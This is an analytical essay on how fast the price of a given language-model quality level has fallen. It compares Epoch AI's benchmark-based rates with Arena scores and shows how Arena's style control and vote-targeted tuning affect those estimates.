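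While the cost of a given score fell, the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose. Newer models were larger and reasoned for longer, and running SWE-bench Verified on some of them cost thousands of dollars. Artificial Analysis' "smiling curve" shows the same two trends. *Razavi-Bench* found both trends a year later on single questions. Among questions that models had answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July 2026, the median correct answer cost 5.2 cents from the older models and 3.9 cents from the newer ones. This small saving arose because cheap models had started to get the answers right. Within each question, a correct answer had become more expensive because answers lengthened faster than token prices fell.

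Gundlach and colleagues concluded that overall progress was closer to 10-fold a year than to the 1,000-fold at the top of Epoch AI's range. They gave three reasons for the difference. Their costs include the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data start in April 2024, after the first rush of price cuts. And they fitted each trend to almost ten times as many models as Epoch AI had.

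## Epoch AI's estimates, and why Arena scores give faster declines

Epoch AI's March 2025 price table measures price declines on Chatbot Arena and five tests with fixed questions. At the level of the first GPT-4, the decline is unusually fast on Arena compared with the other tests, but later changes to Arena's own scores remove most of the difference.

### How Epoch AI fits a rate

Epoch AI starts from a threshold model and goes through the later models in order of release. A model joins the list if it scores at least as high as the threshold model and costs less than every earlier model that did. Prices weight input three to one, and the list leaves out reasoning models, because their long answers make a price per token misleading. At GPT-4's Arena score, the list has six models:

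| Model | Release | Arena score | Price | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | March 2023 | 1,186 | $37.50 | $87.40 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 1,256 | $15.00 | $5.28 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | 1,201 | $6.00 | $1.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 1,206 | $0.89 | $0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 1,227 | $0.13 | $0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | October 2024 | 1,211 | $0.07 | $0.10 |

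The last column comes from a straight line through the logarithms of the prices:

ln(price) = a − b × time

The annual factor is e^b, which can also be calculated from any two fitted prices. The fitted price falls from $87.40 to $5.28 in the 0.65 years between the first two models, so the factor is (87.40/5.28)^(1/0.65), or about 75.

The line fits loosely. GPT-4 cost less than half its fitted price, and from the first model to the last the actual price fell 536-fold, or 56-fold a year. The fitted line falls faster than that because most of the drop came in the spring of 2024, in the middle of the list.

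The steepest step, from $0.89 to $0.13 in three weeks, probably has the wrong date. Google had cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Flash shortly before AI News listed it in August 2024, and $0.13 matches the price after the cut. Most of Epoch AI's prices come from Artificial Analysis, which lists current prices rather than launch prices, as Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues point out in a 2025 LessWrong post. The error matters little here, since the table also has Google's Gemma 2 9B at $0.13 in June.

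Across all benchmarks and thresholds, Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50. The fastest trends all began after January 2024. When the researchers dropped earlier data, the median rose to 200, and the rates increased even for levels that models had reached before 2024. They concluded that the decline had sped up, but warned that it was "less clear" whether the fastest rates would persist. By December, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) described the result as a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

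### How one model can change the rate

Epoch AI requires at least four models for a trend but sets no minimum period. Its annual factor of about 900 is for matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, using a list of four models spanning seven months. The last, Microsoft's Phi 4, cost $0.12 and scored 53%, exactly the threshold. Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at around three percentage points. If Phi 4 had scored 52%, the list would have continued with DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18, and the annual factor would have been about 150.

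The list also leaves out periods when prices don't change. At GPT-4's Arena score, the list ends in October 2024, and the next four months of data contain nothing cheaper. Including those months reduces the annual price decline from 56-fold to 27-fold.

### Arena next to the other benchmarks

The table below converts the fitted prices into annual factors. MMLU tests general knowledge, HumanEval tests coding, and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

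| Level held fixed | MMLU | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | – | – | – | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 16 | 37 | 40 | – | 75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 36 | – | 46 | 170 | 245 |
| GPT-4o | – | – | 870 | 700 | 180 |

Arena gives the fastest price decline at the levels of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. It matches MMLU at GPT-3.5 Turbo's level and gives the slowest decline of the three at GPT-4o's level. The order at GPT-4's level also depends on the fitted line. When calculated from only the first and last prices, the decline is fastest for HumanEval, at 78-fold a year, followed by Arena at 56, GPQA at 27 and MMLU at 17.

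Prices fell much faster at a fixed Arena score than at a fixed MMLU score because small, cheap models matched GPT-4 on Arena first. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4 by 41 points on Arena but scored 79% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86%. Flash-8B also beat GPT-4 on Arena but scored 75% on MMLU. No model as cheap as these matched GPT-4 on MMLU until Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. A plausible reason is that small models can store fewer facts, which MMLU tests directly but everyday chats may not require.

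In *Welcome to LLMflation*, Appenzeller (2024), of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), also used MMLU and estimated that the price of a given score fell tenfold a year. When GPT-3 became publicly available in November 2021, it was the only model with an MMLU score of 42, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, Llama 3.2 3B reached that score for $0.06. At a score of 83, the price had fallen 62-fold since GPT-4's release, or about 12-fold a year.

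Appenzeller averaged input and output prices equally and considered only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which left out Google's cheap Gemini models. His rates are still close to the 12-fold and 16-fold annual price declines that Epoch AI's data show for GPT-3's and GPT-4's MMLU scores, so at least on this benchmark, the result doesn't depend much on who does the calculation.

### Scoring the GPT-4 list again

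Comparing prices at a fixed score only works if the score means the same thing throughout. In Arena's ranking on 18 November 2026, GPT-4-0314 is 302nd. GPT-4 Turbo is still ahead, at 279th, but the other four models in the GPT-4 list now rank below GPT-4-0314.

Style control, Arena's correction for length and formatting, explains most of the change. Cherry Studio's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), a copy of Arena's ranking from June 2025, has scores without the correction and ranks both with and without it:

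| Model | Lead over GPT-4 in Epoch AI's data | Lead in June 2025, no style control | Rank in June 2025, no style control | Rank in June 2025, style control | Rank in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0314 | – | – | 110 | 89 | 302 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 15 | 14 | 103 | 92 | 308 |
| Llama 3 70B | 20 | 20 | 98 | 93 | 311 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 40 | 88 | 86 | 305 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25 | 26 | 92 | 105 | 325 |

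Without style control, the gaps had hardly changed since Epoch AI collected its data, and they were too large to be noise, since the margins of error were only two or three points. With style control, GPT-4 passed three of the four models. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was still three places ahead of GPT-4 in June 2025 and is now three places behind. Chance or later changes in method could easily produce that difference.

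A list limited to models that still rank above GPT-4 goes from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o at $7.50 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19, both in May 2024, then to Gemma 2 27B at $0.26 in June. The September version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Arena lists separately as 002 and ranks 281st, lowers the price to $0.13. Gemma 2 27B ranks only four places above GPT-4, but without it the list would still reach $0.26 in July, when the much higher-ranked GPT-4o mini launched.

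The price fell from $37.50 to $0.13 in eighteen months, a 288-fold drop, or about 40-fold a year. A fitted line gives 33-fold a year, less than half the original 75-fold and slightly below the rates for HumanEval and GPQA. At GPT-4's level, then, the price decline was faster on Arena mostly because its scores counted appealing style as quality.

The 58-fold price drop that impressed Shawn Wang in July 2024, however, holds under the new scores, because GPT-4o mini still ranks above the GPT-4 Turbo of November 2023.

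### Do votes measure ability?

Whether the corrected list is better depends on what the buyer wants, since some people value headings and thorough answers. But when a model wins votes with longer answers, the buyer also pays for more tokens. A chart that combines uncorrected scores with prices per token includes the benefit of those extra words but not their cost.

Formatting can matter as much as length. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 8th when LMSYS corrected only for length, and to 11th when LMSYS corrected only for headings, bold text and lists. On hard prompts, it fell from 4th to 11th after both corrections, so its style had helped it there too.

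Companies can also tune models to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to please voters. Mark Zuckerberg later said in an interview that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could be "way at the top" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version, which lacked this tuning, was 50th in Cherry Studio's copy in June. Zuckerberg had an interest in playing down a ranking where Meta's public model did poorly, but the gap between the two versions supports his claim.

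*Private testing* can inflate scores without any tuning. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some companies tested several models on Arena without disclosing it and published only selected scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions and each score has a standard error of five points, the highest score will be about eight points too high on average. New votes after the release should correct that error, but they won't undo an advantage from training on what voters like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that companies with closed models had much better access to Arena's data than open-weight developers did, which makes such training easier for the closed-model companies.

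These effects mostly make prices appear to fall faster. OpenAI released GPT-4-0314 before Arena opened, so it could not have tuned the model for Arena's voters, but the developers of every later model could try. If their tuning worked, cheap models would seem to match GPT-4 sooner than they did. Style control adjusts only for length and formatting, so a model that flatters its users, for example, would keep that advantage.

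Arena responded to the Llama 4 case by publishing more than 2,000 of the votes and adding the public version to the ranking. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena said it was changing its policies to prevent such confusion and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. When Arena released its past rankings, it credited outside studies with insights that it had "acted on internally". The rankings are available with and without style control, so anyone can repeat the comparison above for other dates, but they don't include how many private versions a company tried first.

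Fixed tests also have problems. Epoch AI notes that developers may train on benchmark questions by accident or use their knowledge of a test to guide training, and that this seems to have become more common since 2024. Phi 4 sets the final, lowest price in nine of the 17 trends that Epoch AI fitted to benchmarks other than Arena, so those trends depend on its test scores. It equalled GPT-4o on GPQA, but Arena ranks it 326th, below even the first GPT-4. It may answer test questions well but chat in a way people don't enjoy, or its training may have been unusually close to the tests. In either case, Arena votes give a buyer who wants a chatbot information that the test scores don't.

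Arena's visitors also keep bringing new questions, so developers can't just train a model to memorise the answers. Arena's founders found that visitors' votes agreed closely with experts' judgements. This supports using votes to measure which answer is better in a chat, which is narrower than measuring what a model can do.

### Why the lowest prices levelled off

On both versions of the list, most of the price decline came before the end of 2024. Comparing them with the 500-fold fall that Arena reported in May 2026 requires Arena's weighting, which counts output prices three times as heavily as input prices. Gemini 1.5 Flash's input price was $0.075 in late 2024, and its blended price of $0.13 implies an output price of about $0.30. Its price under Arena's weighting was therefore about $0.24, compared with $52.50 for GPT-4. Even on the stricter list, then, the price had fallen more than 200-fold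 by September 2024. Over the next twenty months it fell from $0.24 to Arena's $0.10, a rate of about 1.7-fold a year.

Prices at GPT-4o's level have followed the same pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached that level in February 2025 at $0.10 for input and $0.40 for output, or about $0.33 with Arena's weighting. On Arena's frontier of September 2026, Qwen3 30B A3B cost $0.16 at the same level, so the price had only halved in nineteen months. Models across that frontier from 1,274 to 1,475 points cost between $0.07 and $0.21. Prices seem to fall quickly until they reach this range and then more slowly, at every quality level.

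Competition may explain part of this. Gundlach and colleagues argue that price cuts from competition stop once prices approach the cost of running a model. Among open-weight models alone, they found that prices fell 7-fold to 28-fold a year, much slower than in the market as a whole at high levels of quality. By mid-2025, the overall decline was already slowing towards the open-weight rate. Epoch AI had looked for evidence that shrinking profit margins drove the price drops but found no clear evidence, so the argument rests mainly on the difference between the two trends.

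Some technical savings are also hard to repeat. Appenzeller lists *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to reduce memory and computation. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 makes a model at least four times as efficient but leaves few bits to remove. He expected the price decline to continue, possibly at a slower rate.

Google, meanwhile, used its progress to improve its cheap models and charged more for them. Epoch AI lists Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13 per million tokens and 2.0 Flash at $0.18, weighting input to output three to one. On the same weighting, the April 2025 launch prices that Willison gives for 2.5 Flash average $0.26, or $0.99 with reasoning switched on. There may be little demand for anything cheaper than the old models. At $0.10 per million tokens, a thousand exchanges of average length on Arena cost less than four cents, and few customers would change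 provider to save half of that.

The prices of better models had more room to fall. Willison recorded that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which led Arena in April 2025, cost $1.25 for input and $10 for output, or $7.81 with Arena's weighting. By September 2026, GLM-5.3-Flash ranked above it and cost $0.21. That is a 37-fold fall in under eighteen months, or about 12-fold a year. The price of GPT-4-level performance hardly changed over the same period.
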